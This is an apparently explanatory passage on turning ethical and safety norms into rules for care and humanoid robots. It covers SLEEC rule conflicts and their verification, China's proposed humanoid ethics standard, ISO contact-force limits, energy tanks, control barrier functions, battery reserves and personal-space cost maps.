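A solver is a program that searches for a way to make a set of logical statements all true. It will miss the problem in the last row if it has only the two rules. "Open" and "keep closed" are separate variables, and the solver can simply set both to true. The engineer has to add a line stating that the robot cannot do both:

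- ¬(open ∧ keep closed)

Now the engineer enters the facts of the last row: asked, ¬dressed, distressed. The third line of the curtain rule gives "open", the manager's rule gives "keep closed", and the added line does not allow both. No assignment satisfies all three, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

The engineer also has to have the solver check that every combination of sensed facts leaves the robot at least one permitted response. It isn't enough that the rules are consistent, because they can all hold together if no undressed and distressed resident ever asks, and the robot can't control who asks. With three yes-or-no facts, there are only eight combinations to check. Troquard and colleagues prove that working out what the robot must do is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case for large rulesets. Care-robot rulesets are small enough that this doesn't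 matter much.

The manager and the people who wrote the curtain rule still have to settle whether distress outweighs privacy.

### Conflicts that depend on timing

Some conflicts appear only when events happen in a certain order. ALMI must call the emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm. It must also call them within four minutes of finding the user on the floor, unless she does not assent, in which case it must not call during those four minutes.

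Suppose she falls, refuses help, and a smoke alarm goes off one minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by minute three, but the fall rule forbids any call before minute four. If the alarm instead goes off two and a half minutes after the fall, the robot can obey both rules by calling between minute four and minute four and a half. On a plain reading of the rules, they conflict only if the alarm goes off in the first two minutes. Calinescu and colleagues give this window as three minutes instead of two, and in one passage they also give the ban as three minutes instead of four. Software called a model checker can find such conflicts by exploring the possible sequences of events and clock ticks.

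Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict because the robot then has at least a minute after every alarm in which it may call. But the rule then protects the user's refusal for only one minute instead of four, even when there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would solve the same problem without shortening the ban. In their account of the finished robot, the smoke alarm does take priority, so the shorter ban seems unnecessary.

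A different tool checks the ruleset as a whole and reveals a worse problem. The original rule stops the robot from calling for help when a fall knocks someone out, because an unconscious person cannot assent. The repaired rule applies the ban only if the user is responsive. ALMI then needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reaction, so the team returns to the first step.

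Verification can also catch a design that breaks a rule nobody disputes. In one example, engineers let the robot finish its current job before it handles an emergency. The verification tool returns a sequence of events in which the user falls while ALMI is fetching ingredients, and five minutes pass before the robot calls for help.

### Running the rules on a robot

Calinescu and colleagues propose a process and survey the tools for it, but they don't run an experiment. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built a system that applies SLEEC rules while a robot is working. They wrote nine rules for a humanoid that helps diabetic patients with exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre. One part of the software turns sensor data into yes-or-no conditions, such as "the user is not exercising". Another works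 out which obligations follow. A third converts these obligations into tasks, which override whatever the robot had planned.

The software produced the expected obligation in all 750 test cases, which were generated with random conditions. The average delay was 76.1 milliseconds and the longest was 104, with less than 2 milliseconds spent evaluating the rules. This is easily fast enough to decide whether to wake a patient for lunch, but too slow to limit the force of a push, since Salehi's simulated arm reads the contact force about 76 times during the average delay.

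They also tried 110 artificial rulesets, the largest with 60 rules of 20 clauses each. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but stayed below about 300 milliseconds for sets of around 300 clauses. The nine care rules have 23 clauses in total, so speed is not a serious obstacle.

The perfect score on the 750 cases does not show whether a robot can tell that a patient is in pain or cares about privacy, because the test program supplied those conditions directly. De Sanctis and colleagues also ran one rule on a real humanoid robot, ARI, but without the rule's time limit, which the prototype does not yet support.

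The expected answers also came from the rules themselves, so a perfect score shows only that the software follows the rules, not that they are right. One rule, as printed, seems to contain a mistake. If a patient wants privacy but the room is too warm to close the door, the robot should ask for permission to leave it open, "unless permission was not asked", in which case it does nothing. Under a literal reading of this rule, the robot never asks. The rule was presumably meant to say "unless permission was already asked". If the code contained the same mistake, all 750 cases could still have passed.

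The exercise rule has nested exceptions. When a patient stops exercising, the robot shows her the next exercise after a minute, unless she did too few repetitions, in which case it encourages her. If it has already encouraged her, it asks what she wants to do, unless she also has physical problems from the exercise, in which case it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. A patient who stops early because her knee hurts therefore gets encouragement first. If she finished all her repetitions before the pain began, she gets the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary software. That may be reasonable, but it means the ethical rules don't cover the most urgent duty.

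The researchers checked the ruleset with four academics, all of whom had published on SLEEC methods and worked in areas related to computer science. These interviews improved several rules. The researchers interviewed no patients or nurses, although the procedure asks for the views of the people affected. Patients might object to some of the rules. For example, unless her blood sugar is low, a patient who asks for food between meals gets an explanation of why she can't eat. The researchers acknowledge that this rule takes away some of her autonomy and dignity, and she might well think that an adult should be able to decide when to eat.

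### China's proposed standard

A government that wants to write norms for every humanoid robot on its market faces the same problems on a larger scale. On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a plan for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, lists the standard's main requirements. A robot would have to keep indicating that it is a robot, and the user would have to actively confirm intimate physical contact. The standard would also limit "excessive" emotional companionship, forbid robots from inducing emotional dependence, and require a one-touch way to turn off a robot's emotional mode.

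None of this is binding yet. N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026) reports that the ministry is taking comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to start the project, not on a final text. If the project goes ahead, the drafters, who include the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, will have 18 months to write the standard. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Administrative Measures for National Standards* (2022), drafting, a request for comments, technical review and approval all come after a project starts.

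The one-touch switch is the easiest of these requirements to turn into a rule, because it specifies an event and a response. Self-identification is harder. According to Global Times (2026), robots must identify themselves for as long as they are switched on, but according to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026), they must do so when someone switches them on. A programmer would have to treat the first as a lasting condition and the second as a single event. If the duty is constant, someone also has to choose a suitable signal, since a spoken reminder every minute would keep a patient awake and a blind patient could not see a light on the robot's chest.

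#### What "intimate contact" has to mean

The published summaries of the plan do not define intimate contact. Two natural definitions give different answers in ordinary care.

| Contact | Intimate by body area (chest, groin, buttocks)? | Intimate by purpose (affection or sex)? |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding a wrist through an exercise | No | No |
| Washing a patient's groin | Yes | No |
| A long hug around the shoulders | No | Yes |
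| Catching a falling patient around the chest | Yes | No |

The definition by body area suits a robot that can track where its hands are on someone's body. The definition by purpose is also practical, since the robot's planner usually has a label for the task, and "hug" is a different label from "wash". But the robot can't look up how the contact feels to the person. A standard could count contact as intimate if it met either definition. That would cover both contact with the groin and hugs, but it would also require the robot to ask permission while someone is falling. The standard would therefore need an exception for falls and another for unconscious people, who can't confirm contact.

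The drafters must also decide what counts as confirmation. A patient who agrees to a wash in the morning may or may not have agreed to one in the evening. Calinescu and colleagues point out that people renew consent over days or weeks, whereas a robot's decision cycles take fractions of a second, so the designer has to choose when a "yes" expires. The robots are also meant for childcare, where it is unclear whether the child or the parent should confirm, and for elderly people, some of whom will have dementia. Someone has to answer these questions before engineers can begin the separate job of turning the rule into limits on the robot's movements.

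Emotional dependence is harder still, because it builds up inside a person over months. Separate guidelines from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, which are not a mandatory product standard, address it by barring developers from making longer use or stronger attachment a goal of optimisation, according to Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation*. An inspector could check this by examining what the developer trained the robot to maximise, without having to measure anyone's feelings. But people may become dependent on a robot even if nobody designed it for that.

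### Why the exceptions do not run out

Each of these rules needed another exception as soon as someone thought of another case. Alan Turing doubted that anyone could write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. Calinescu and colleagues cite his remark when they ask how a team can know its ruleset is sufficient. Philosophers and computer scientists have given several reasons to think he was right.

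One problem is that general words leave some cases undecided. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general words their open texture. He traced it to two limits on anyone who makes rules: they can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't settled what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. "Undressed" has the same problem, since a resident might be wearing a towel, or a hospital gown that is open at the back. Better cameras won't help, because even if the robot sees the gown perfectly well, someone still has to decide whether a resident wearing it counts as undressed.

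The philosopher Jonathan Dancy's particularism raises a deeper difficulty, which would remain even if every word were precise. On this view, a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him, but it is no reason at all if he stole the book from a library. The curtain rule treats the resident's distress as a reason to open the curtains. But if she is distressed because she thinks a stranger is watching her window, and she wants the curtains open so that she can check, her distress is a reason to keep them closed, at least until she is dressed.

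A defender of principles can reply that the real reason was distress that opening the curtains would relieve, not distress in general. This may rescue the principle, and cases that people can judge without being able to state a rule do not by themselves prove that no principle exists. But the better principle is harder for a robot to apply, because the robot has to detect the cause of her distress and predict what would ease it.

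Another problem is knowing which facts to check. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969 as a technical difficulty in logic. A program that reasons about opening the curtains needs to know what this changes, but also that the resident's clothes, the furniture and almost everything else stay as they were. Writing down every unchanged fact separately is impractical, but logicians have found workable shortcuts, such as assuming that things stay the same unless an action is known to change them.

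Philosophers use the name for a broader problem, which Daniel Dennett illustrated in 1984 with a story about robots and a bomb. One robot pulls its spare battery out of a room on a wagon without realising that the bomb on the wagon will come too. Its successor tries to work out every consequence of its actions, and the bomb goes off while it is still proving irrelevant ones, such as that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Opening the curtains could be wrong because the resident has a migraine, her roommate is asleep or a window cleaner is outside. The curtain rule has no variable for any of these, and a robot that checked every such possibility would never finish deciding. Today's language models are good at suggesting which facts matter in an everyday scene, so the problem is less severe than it was in 1984, but they can still miss something important.

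De Sanctis and colleagues assume that their ruleset is complete, so their software treats a situation as ethically acceptable when no rule applies. If nobody wrote a rule for the window cleaner, the software would treat that situation as acceptable. They acknowledge that their ruleset may be incomplete.

### Narrow tasks and a duty to ask

A robot needs rules only for the circumstances in which it can do something that matters. For example, a robot that only opens curtains can't give the wrong medicine, so it needs no exceptions about medicine. Designers can shorten the list of rules further by removing capabilities, which the SLEEC procedure explicitly allows.

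When the rules don't cover a situation, the robot can ask someone. Five of the nine rules of De Sanctis and colleagues have at least one clause that tells the robot to ask the patient or notify a nurse. The Chinese research guidelines similarly tell developers of highly autonomous robots to specify when a human must confirm. A general instruction to ask replaces a long list of exceptions and leaves the decision with a person who can notice unforeseen ones, such as the window cleaner.

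This seems right for machines like ALMI. It is less convincing for the humanoids that China's standard would cover, which companies want to sell for companionship, elderly care, childcare and public service. A robot that does all of these has no narrow task to limit its list of exceptions.

Asking for help also depends on the robot detecting that it needs help. The curtain rule gives a definite answer when the roommate is asleep, so nothing prompts the robot to ask. If it asked whenever there was any chance that something was missing, the nurses would soon ignore it. At three in the morning, there may be nobody to ask. The designer then has to choose what the robot does while it waits, and doing nothing is a poor choice if it is supporting a patient who can't stand.

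## Limiting the energy a robot can store, use and pass to a person

A robot arm that bumps into someone's chest presses hardest about 28 milliseconds after contact, according to the figures used below. The rule software of De Sanctis and colleagues is too slow to respond in that time, and nobody could answer a question that quickly. Protecting people from a blow therefore requires limiting the robot's energy before contact.

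Engineers use energetic constraints for at least four purposes, and each serves a different norm.

| Quantity | Timescale | Norm it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Energy passed to a body in contact | Milliseconds | Don't cause pain or injury |
| Energy the controller puts into motion | Seconds | Keep the machine controllable, so that a mistake can't turn into a blow |
| Charge left in the battery | Hours | Stay able to do the job that people rely on |
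| Total electricity used | Years | Don't waste resources or add to pollution that other people have to bear |

The environmental norm has the least in common with the others. A humanoid that draws 200 watts on average over an eight-hour shift (an invented but plausible figure) uses 5.8 million joules, more than three million times what a robot may pass to a person's chest in a collision. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) gives an official forecast that China will build more than 100,000 humanoids this year. If each worked one such shift a day, they would use about 58 gigawatt-hours a year. Whether that is too much depends on how the electricity is generated and what the robots replace, and no single movement makes the difference. It is therefore better for the owner to weigh total consumption when buying a robot or scheduling its work than for the robot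 to treat it as a constraint on individual actions.

A robot that moves more slowly carries less energy into a collision but can use more energy overall. If a 50-kilogram robot travels at 0.5 metres per second instead of 1, it carries 19 joules less into any collision. A one-minute delivery then takes two minutes, though, and if the robot's computers and sensors draw 100 watts, they use an extra 6,000 joules. Salehi hoped that saving energy would make a robot gentle, whereas here the gentler robot uses more energy.

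### How hard a robot may bump into someone

The best-known contact limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for robots that share a workspace with factory workers. It sets a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for industrial robot systems, includes these limits unchanged in its Annex M. The new edition also now uses "collaborative" to describe only applications, not robots. This makes sense because the same light arm is far more dangerous when fitted with a knife.

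The rehabilitation arm falls outside this standard. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) lists the exclusions from Part 1, which include medical robots, service robots that deal with the public, consumer products and equipment for lifting people. The permitted values may not apply to those machines, even though the same physics does.

The limits are meant to mark the onset of pain, which comes before injury. Researchers in Mainz pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification doubles the limits, except on the skull, forehead and face.

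Sources disagree about how well supported the limits are. According to a report on later tests for DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance, the existing limits came from a literature survey and had never been verified in experiments on people. The most likely explanation is that the pressure limits came from the Mainz study and the force limits from the survey. The later tests used a pendulum and a pressure probe on more than 100 people and produced replacement values. Limits based on healthy adults may still be too high for a child or a frail patient.

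#### From a force to a speed

A robot can control its speed before an accidental collision but not the force of the collision, so the specification converts the force limit into a speed limit.

1. Treat the flesh as a spring of stiffness k. A force F compresses it by F/k and stores energy E = F²/2k.
2. Treat the robot and the body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, on either side of the spring. The robot arrives at speed v and the body part is at rest. The spring is shortest when both are moving at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is m_R·v/(m_R + m_H).
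3. Together, the two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot brought. The difference is ½μv², where μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H) is the reduced mass, and all of it is in the spring.
4. Setting ½μv² equal to F²/2k gives the highest permitted speed, v = F/√(μk).

Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, object that the specification makes the speed limit too strict by assuming a fully inelastic collision, with no rebound. Zanella and colleagues seem to show that the derivation doesn't need this assumption. The force peaks before any rebound starts, so the rebound can't affect the peak.

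For the chest, the specification gives a force limit of 140 newtons, or 280 for a brief contact, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. The most energy the chest may take in a brief contact is therefore 280²/50,000 ≈ 1.57 joules, about what a 1-kilogram bag of sugar gains by falling 16 centimetres. The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus whatever it is carrying. With empty hands, the permitted speeds are:

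| Mass of moving parts | Effective mass of robot | Reduced mass μ | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 10 kg | 8 kg | 0.63 m/s |
| 40 kg | 20 kg | 13.3 kg | 0.48 m/s |
| Extremely heavy | No limit | 40 kg | 0.28 m/s |

Doubling the moving mass lowers the permitted speed by about 23 percent. Further increases have less and less effect, because a very heavy robot carries the person along, and the compression then depends on the person's mass.

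The specification's estimate of the robot's mass is crude. An arm feels heavier or lighter depending on its posture and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues point out that the estimate is usually too high but sometimes too low. When it is too low, the robot may move faster than is safe.

#### Trapped hands, small edges and poor eyesight

The formula assumes that the person can recoil from the blow. Someone standing against a wall can't, so μ becomes the robot's whole effective mass. For a chest hit by the lighter robot above, with the 140-newton limit for lasting contact, this lowers the permitted speed only slightly, from 0.31 to 0.28 metres per second. For a hand, which has an effective mass of only 0.6 kilograms, the speed falls from 0.68 to 0.16. Zanella and colleagues criticise the specification for lowering the force limit in lasting contacts while still calculating as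 if the hand could recoil. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) avoids this problem. Its speed limits for a blow to the hand, 0.26 metres per second for a UR10e arm and 0.32 for a lighter KUKA iiwa, fit the formula for a trapped hand.

The permitted force also depends on the contact area. According to DGUV (2019), it rises in proportion to the area when the area is small, because the pressure limit applies there. Over the breastbone, that limit is 120 newtons per square centimetre for lasting contact, so a protruding bolt head of half a square centimetre may press with only 60 newtons instead of 140. The permitted speed falls in the same proportion.

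The contact limits depend on which part of the body the robot might hit, so a robot without good perception can stay within them only by moving very slowly. Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for a Franka Panda, a seven-jointed research arm. If the arm can recognise that it might hit a chest and that the person is free to recoil, it may move at about 1.5 metres per second on average. If it can't tell which part of the body is in the way, it has to assume the face and slow down to 0.15 metres per second, or to 0.10 if the person might also be trapped.

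The limits also concern collisions, and standards give little guidance on prolonged contact. Guiding a patient's arm for half an hour, for example, can strain a joint or muscle without exceeding a collision limit.

### The energy a controller adds

Something in the robot has to keep it below the permitted speed, including when the planner or a trained model asks for more. Many robots that touch people use impedance control, in which the motors imitate a spring and a damper:

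F = K(x_target − x) − D·v

Here K is the stiffness of the imitation spring, D is its damping, and x_target is the hand's target position. The spring exists only in software, but the motors supply real energy when it relaxes. Califano, Logmans and Roozing (2024), in *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions*, demonstrated this by tying a robot's hand down with a string and moving its target up by 25 centimetres. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the string held 50 newtons and the imitation spring stored 6.25 joules. When they released the string, the arm shot upwards with about 1.7 joules of kinetic energy. A patient who suddenly stops resisting would release the arm in the same way.

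Changing the stiffness can also add energy. If Salehi's adaptive arm went from its softest setting to its stiffest while the spring was stretched by 2 centimetres, the stored energy would rise from 0.6 to 1.6 joules without any movement. *Compliant Non-Prehensile Pushing Manipulation* (2026) lists varying impedance and a controller that keeps pushing against an obstacle among the ways a controlled robot can gain energy during contact.

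#### Passivity

A system is passive if its stored energy never grows faster than the environment supplies it. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) writes this as Ė ≤ p, where E is the robot's stored energy, Ė is its rate of change and p is the power flowing in from the environment. A spring is passive because it returns only the energy someone put into it. Passivity is useful because a passive robot remains stable in contact with any passive environment, so the engineer doesn't need a model of the person it touches.

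Passivity alone does not prevent high-impact forces, although the same paper says it does. A set mousetrap is passive, since it adds nothing to the energy already in its spring, but it can still strike hard. Zanella and colleagues call the idea that passivity means safety a common misconception, because a system with a large but finite store of energy can release it dangerously fast. For this reason, some newer controllers limit power as well as energy.

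#### Energy tanks

An energy tank enforces passivity by limiting the energy a robot's controller may use. The tank is a number in the software that represents how much of that energy is left. Every movement that drives the robot forward lowers the number, and braking raises it. Benzi and colleagues set the starting amount so that the robot's kinetic energy can't exceed a chosen limit.

For example, an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms might start at rest with 1.5 joules in its tank. Accelerating to 0.4 metres per second uses 0.8 joules and leaves 0.7. Reaching 0.5 metres per second uses another 0.45 joules and leaves 0.25. If the planner then sets a target of 0.6 metres per second, which would need another 0.55 joules, the software scales down the motor force and the arm levels off just below 0.55 metres per second.

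A simple tank of this kind would be useless for therapy. A patient's arm weighs about 3.5 kilograms, so raising its centre of mass by 30 centimetres takes about 10 joules, and the tank would be empty after 4 centimetres. Benzi and colleagues solve this by crediting the tank with any energy that leaves the robot through contact, so the lift can continue. If someone pushes the robot, a variable damper absorbs any energy that would break the limit. The robot's kinetic energy stays capped at every moment, but the tank no longer limits the total energy the robot passes to the patient over a session, so it can't replace a therapist's decision about how much exercise is enough. Benzi and colleagues tested the design only in simulation.

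The size of the tank is hard to choose. A robot with too little energy in its tank may give up partway through a task, while a tank with too much never runs low and so never restrains the robot, even though the proof of passivity still holds. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026) found other faults in a 1-joule tank it used as a baseline: violations of passivity of up to 1.17 joules during an impact, fast movement at start-up, and chattering. The paper promotes a rival method, and researchers rarely tune a baseline as carefully as their own design, but a 1.17-joule error is large next to a 1.57-joule limit.

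### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function does a similar job without a running account. The engineer defines a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. To limit kinetic energy, this is

h = E_max − ½mv²

where m is the robot's effective mass and v its speed. The software then permits only motor commands that satisfy

ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. In words, the safety margin may shrink, but the less of it remains, the more slowly it may do so. For a mass moving in a straight line, ḣ = −F·v, so the condition becomes F·v ≤ αh. The motors may add energy only at a rate proportional to the remaining margin.

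In this example, the arm has a mass of 10 kilograms, E_max is 1.8 joules and α is 5 per second. Under the chest formula, the arm could have 1.96 joules before impact, because only part of its energy goes into compressing the chest. The planner continuously commands a forward push of 20 newtons.

| Speed (m/s) | Kinetic energy (J) | Margin h (J) | Largest permitted push (N) | What the motors do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
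| 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 40 | Push with 20 N |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 22.5 | Push with 20 N |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 12.5 | Push with 12.5 N |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.55 | 5.5 | Push with 5.5 N |
| 0.6 | 1.80 | 0 | 0 | Coast |
| 0.7, after someone shoves the arm | 2.45 | −0.65 | −4.6 | Brake with 4.6 N |

The arm carries out the planner's commands unchanged until it reaches about 0.32 metres per second. After that, the margin below the limit halves every 0.14 seconds, and the arm approaches 0.6 metres per second without crossing it, so the limit works as a constraint rather than a penalty.

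Califano and colleagues tested such a filter on a real Panda arm. When they moved the target 40 centimetres sideways, the arm reached 2.3 joules without the filter and stayed within a 1-joule limit with it. They proved that the filter can only take energy out of the robot, so it can't make a passive controller less passive. The filter needs no information about how the planner works, so an engineer can put it around a trained model that nobody fully understands. It does need a good estimate of the robot's mass in each posture, which the tank of Benzi and colleagues does not.

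The guarantee weakens when a person pushes the robot. If the push steadily adds power P and the filter can't sense it, the robot's energy settles P/α joules above the limit. A 10-watt push therefore causes an excess of 0.2 joules when α is 50 and 2 joules when α is 5. With a high α, however, the filter brakes late and hard. In the string experiment, with α at 50, the motors couldn't respond quickly enough and the arm briefly exceeded the limit.

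A limit on total kinetic energy can also be stricter than necessary, since it slows a robot even when it is moving away from everyone. *Safety-Critical Control on Lie Groups Using Energy-Augmented Zeroing Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a version that limits only the energy in a chosen direction, such as towards a patient. The filter still needs a value for E_max, which Califano and colleagues leave to other systems that judge how dangerous the situation is. The norm about harm that the filter enforces therefore has to come from outside it.

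### Keeping enough charge

The same mathematics can protect the battery. In 2018, the control engineer Magnus Egerstedt and colleagues proposed robot ecology, which borrows from the study of how animals survive in their habitats. In robot ecology, survival is the constraint and the robot does its task within it, whereas engineers usually treat the task as the goal and the battery as a secondary practical problem.

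In *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, Notomista and Egerstedt (2019) treat keeping a robot's battery charged as an optimisation problem. At each moment, the robot considers only commands that keep the battery above a minimum charge, and chooses the one closest to what its task calls for. Their model assumes the motors always draw maximum power, so the real battery lasts at least as long as the model predicts.

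A minimum charge isn't enough if the charger is far away. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) therefore describes a constraint that each robot must always be able to reach a charging station with a set reserve left. For a hospital delivery robot, the margin could be

h = charge − energy needed to reach the charger − reserve

Suppose the robot has 120 watt-hours left, needs 30 to get back to its charger and must keep 50 in reserve, so the margin h is 40. Driving away from the charger reduces h in two ways, because the robot uses charge and also needs more to get back. After it spends 10 watt-hours going further out, h is 20. After another 10, h is zero and the robot has to turn round.

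*Resilience and Energy-Awareness in Constraint-Driven-Controlled Multi-Robot Systems* (2022) reports a simulation of the method with six robots. Five stayed above the minimum charge throughout. The sixth broke down away from its charging station, and no constraint on its commands could bring it back. The energy constraint also drew robots away from their tasks.

Survival here means that the robot keeps a reserve of charge, chosen by an engineer, because people rely on it. This is much more modest than the self-preservation that Man and Damasio want to give machines. But a strict constraint always protects the reserve, even when someone needs help, and whether it should is a separate question.

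### Injuries and wrongs that stay under the limit

Energy is a poor measure of danger when the object is sharp. A blade that presses on 0.01 square centimetres of skin with 10 newtons of force exerts 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, more than eight times the pressure limit for the breastbone. Pushing it in by a millimetre takes about 0.01 joules, less than a hundredth of what the chest may absorb from a blunt blow. Zanella and colleagues make the same point with a needle and a foam ball that deliver equal energy. A robot that handles scissors therefore needs a rule about where they point, separate from its energy limit.

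A push can also do most of its harm by causing a fall. When a standing 70-kilogram person falls, their centre of mass drops by nearly a metre, which releases about 600 joules. The robot supplies only the small push that starts the fall. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which a woman says that a small delivery robot struck her repeatedly. According to Gazeta.ru (2026), she is a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University who says that the robot, made by Starship Technologies, turned round and knocked her over. The police report noted a cut of about 10 centimetres on her arm, and her representatives say that she also fractured her spine. No court has tested these claims, but limits based on how far flesh compresses would not prevent this kind of injury, because they don't account for whether the person stays upright.

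Energy limits also can't prevent the low-energy wrongs described earlier, such as holding a patient's wrist against her will.

### When cutting the power is the dangerous act

For most industrial robots, the simplest energy limit is a button that cuts the power. A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall. Neura Robotics' 4NE1 humanoid weighs 80 kilograms. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, a fall releases about 700 joules, some 450 times the chest limit, though a person underneath would not absorb all of it. A barrier function can't limit this energy because it works through the motors, which no longer have power. It could also cause a fall, because a robot losing its balance may need to move a leg faster than its energy limit allows.

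Manufacturers are trying several remedies. t3n's *Warum humanoide Roboter ihre eigenen Sicherheitsregeln brauchen* describes how Digit, a warehouse humanoid from Agility Robotics, collapsed face-first onto a concrete floor at a trade fair. Agility wants Digit to slow down when a person comes too close, and perhaps to put down its load and get onto its hands and knees before it switches off. That takes time, so the robot needs a power source that keeps working during the emergency. According to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, Neura's robot first tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, folds up on the spot. Dexmate, a Californian company, avoids the problem by putting its robots on a heavy wheeled base.

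No published ISO safety standard covers this hazard in industry. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and that ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't apply in factories. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap by covering any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay balanced, however many legs or wheels it has. ZDNet Korea reports that ISO approved the project in May 2025 and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. ISO lists the text as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements can still change. Publication is due around May 2028. A second part will deal with how companies install and use the robots.

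Humanoid makers told Mint that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by their robots. They have an interest in saying so, and few humanoids yet work close to people. Digit, for example, works behind walls or laser barriers. There have been smaller accidents. Kikar HaShabbat (2026) reports that a humanoid performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang kicked a child, who was not seriously hurt, and that the organisers stopped the show. Herda (2026) adds in *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy* that the kick hit the child's stomach. In *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Thubron describes a lawsuit against Figure AI by a former head of product safety at the company. He alleges that it dismissed him after he warned that its humanoids could fracture a human skull, and that one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure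 says that it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are false.

ISO 25785-1 would not have applied to the show in Xinjiang because it covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It leaves homes and rehabilitation clinics to other standards.

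## Sharing space with people: distance, context and who must give way

A robot can stay within every contact limit and still roll through the middle of a conversation, cut into a queue, or follow a patient so closely that she speeds up to get away from it. People care about distance well before anything touches them. The anthropologist Edward Hall, who in the 1960s coined the term "proxemics" for the study of personal space, sorted the distances people keep into four zones: intimate (up to about 45 centimetres), personal (up to 1.2 metres), social (up to 3.6 metres) and public. He based the figures mostly on middle-class Americans from the north-east and expected other groups to differ.

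### Distance as a cost

Planners usually handle personal space with a cost map. The software divides the floor into squares, puts a price on entering each one, and searches for the cheapest route. Around each person it adds a hump of extra cost, often a bell curve:

discomfort = e^(−d²/2σ²)

Here d is the distance from the person and σ sets the width of the hump. A route's total penalty is its length plus w times the sum of the discomfort over its squares, where w is a weight the designer chooses.

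Suppose a patient is standing in a hospital lobby and the robot's direct route, 4 metres long, passes 1 metre from her. The robot can move in four directions on a grid of 1-metre squares, and σ is 1 metre.

| Closest distance to the patient | Length (m) | Discomfort | Total cost, w = 1 | Total cost, w = 3 | Total cost, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 4 | 1.42 | **5.4** | 8.3 | 18.2 |
| 2 m | 6 | 0.42 | 6.4 | **7.3** | 10.2 |
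| 3 m | 8 | 0.15 | 8.1 | 8.4 | **9.5** |

The robot takes the direct route until w reaches about 2, then keeps 2 metres away, and switches to the widest detour when w passes about 7. The width of the hump, σ, matters just as much. If the designer halves it to 0.5 metres, the robot takes the direct route until w is about 12.

Designers often stretch the hump of cost around a walking person forward, because she will soon be there. They may also add a separate cost for the space between two people who are talking, since two narrow humps can leave a low-cost path between them.

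Researchers who test these robots also have to decide what counts as too close. *Where Should I Join?* (2026), which tests robots that join queues and conversations, measures how long a robot spends within 0.25 metres of anyone. A robot that stopped 0.3 metres from a stranger would score perfectly on this measure, although it would be well inside Hall's intimate zone.

### Norms that depend on the setting

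No single weight works for a whole hospital. People in a crowded lift stand 40 centimetres apart, so a robot that always kept 2 metres away from people could never get in. But it would be rude for the robot to stand 40 centimetres from someone in a half-empty waiting room.

The psychologist Bertram Malle and the roboticist Matthias Scheutz have argued that a setting brings a set of norms to mind all at once. Someone who walks into a library starts to speak quietly without reviewing every rule they know. A robot that worked this way would attach a context to each rule and apply the rule only when it had reason to think it was in that context.

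*Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016), a paper from Scheutz's laboratory, attaches a degree of certainty to rules of this kind. One rule, with a certainty of at least 0.8, lets the robot infer that a sharp-edged object in a kitchen is for cutting. If the robot is 95 percent sure that it sees a sharp edge and completely sure that it is in a kitchen, its support for the conclusion is 0.95 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.76. If it were only half sure about the kitchen, the support would drop to 0.38.

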